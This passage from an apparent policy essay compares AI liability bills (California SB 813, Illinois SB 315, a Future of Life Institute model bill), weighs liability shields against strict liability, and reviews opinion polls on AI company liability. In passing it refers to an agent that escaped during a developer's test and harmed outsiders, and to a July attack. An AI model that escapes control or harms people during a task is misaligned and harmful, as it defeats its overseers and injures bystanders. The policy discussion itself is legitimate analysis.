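| California SB 813, early version | Certain civil claims | Obtain certification | Claims that the defence defeats | All other claims | Replaced by later versions |
| California SB 813, as signed | None; audits are voluntary | Nothing | Perhaps some liability, if it has had an audit | Their claims, though an audit may weaken them | Signed in September 2026 |
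| Illinois SB 315 | Applies to the largest developers before any harm | Publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits | Private lawsuits under the act itself | Ordinary damages claims | Signed in July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in damage or major disruption of infrastructure | Pay for the harm, even if it was careful | Nothing | Existing claims, plus one that needs no proof of fault | Model bill, published in July 2026 |

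A good case for a liability shield starts with the argument that damages are a weak deterrent to the largest disasters. If the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on a company facing a possible $1 trillion loss, the public might benefit from trading that threat for inspections before a disaster. A certificate would also tell the developer in advance how much care was enough, whereas a jury looking back on a catastrophe can nearly always find a precaution that the developer left out.

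SB 3444 is a poor version of that exchange because it requires no inspection unless the developer chooses the federal route. It also removes liability at a level of harm where the threat of a lawsuit still deters developers. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage in full, so it has a strong reason to prevent an accident of that size. SB 315 has since shown that a state can require outside audits without offering immunity.

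A liability shield might still lead developers to take precautions beyond the legal minimum. SB 315's auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, which may be weak, whereas a private body like the one Ball describes could demand more and update its standards more often than a legislature. A state that tried this could limit the protection to misuse by customers and require insurance for the victims. People outside a test are not the developer's customers, so this would give a state no reason to limit claims by people harmed by an escaped agent.

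Supporters of strict liability point to the difficulty of proving what happened inside a closed laboratory. METR and Redwood's investigators had OpenAI's cooperation when they studied the July attack, but a family suing over a death would probably face a hostile company and have to pay for its own experts. If a developer's carelessness caused $2 billion of damage and the victims had a 30% chance of proving the carelessness, the developer's expected liability would be $600 million. Under strict liability it would be the full $2 billion, provided the victims could show that the model caused the damage.

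Strict liability also removes some uncertainty, because a developer and its insurer would not have to guess what a jury would consider careful. They would still have to estimate how likely an accident was and how much damage it might do. A company could do everything right and still be ruined, but someone must bear the loss, and the developer had a better chance of preventing it than people outside the laboratory.

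The Future of Life Institute overstates the effect of strict liability when it calls it a powerful incentive to prevent every catastrophe. The largest developers could pay for $2 billion of damage and would have good reason to avoid it. They could not cover a $1 trillion loss, so most of the damage would go uncompensated and many worthwhile precautions would be unprofitable. The institute's list of key provisions does not include compulsory insurance, which would at least ensure some payment when a developer has few assets.

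### What polls show

A liability shield takes legal claims away from members of the public, so their opinion of it matters. Polls show clear support for holding companies responsible, but many come from groups that campaign on AI policy, and small differences in wording can change what an answer means.

The most direct result is in the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, where 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harms from the technology they create. This is strong evidence that voters oppose general immunity, but it does not show that they support strict liability, because a voter who thinks only careless companies should pay could also have agreed.

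A second survey, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* on California's SB 1047, found 65% of Californians in favour of the bill and 25% against. Support was highest among Democrats, at 72%, but 57% of Republicans also approved. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined compulsory safety testing with liability for catastrophic harm. Some supporters may have cared only about the testing, so the poll does not measure support for liability alone.

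*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a national poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The poll took place a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the result was not a reaction to it.

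Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned the Bullfinch Group to survey 2,000 adults in September 2025. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% thought AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, 17% did not, and 20% were unsure. The question gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, which may have led more people to say yes.

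The Tech Oversight Project also commissioned surveys in the districts of Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It reported that wide majorities in both opposed efforts to "weaken" protection from catastrophic AI risks and "water down" laws on chatbot safety. Such negative wording makes opposition likely, but the similar results in the two districts fit the agreement between parties in the national poll.

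General support for liability does not show whether voters would give up some claims in return for something they valued more. A fairer poll question about a shield like Ball's would explain that the developer would be inspected annually, that people could not sue it if a customer misused the model, and that a guaranteed fund would compensate victims. Pollsters could then ask the same people whether their answer would change if the developer's own test caused the harm.
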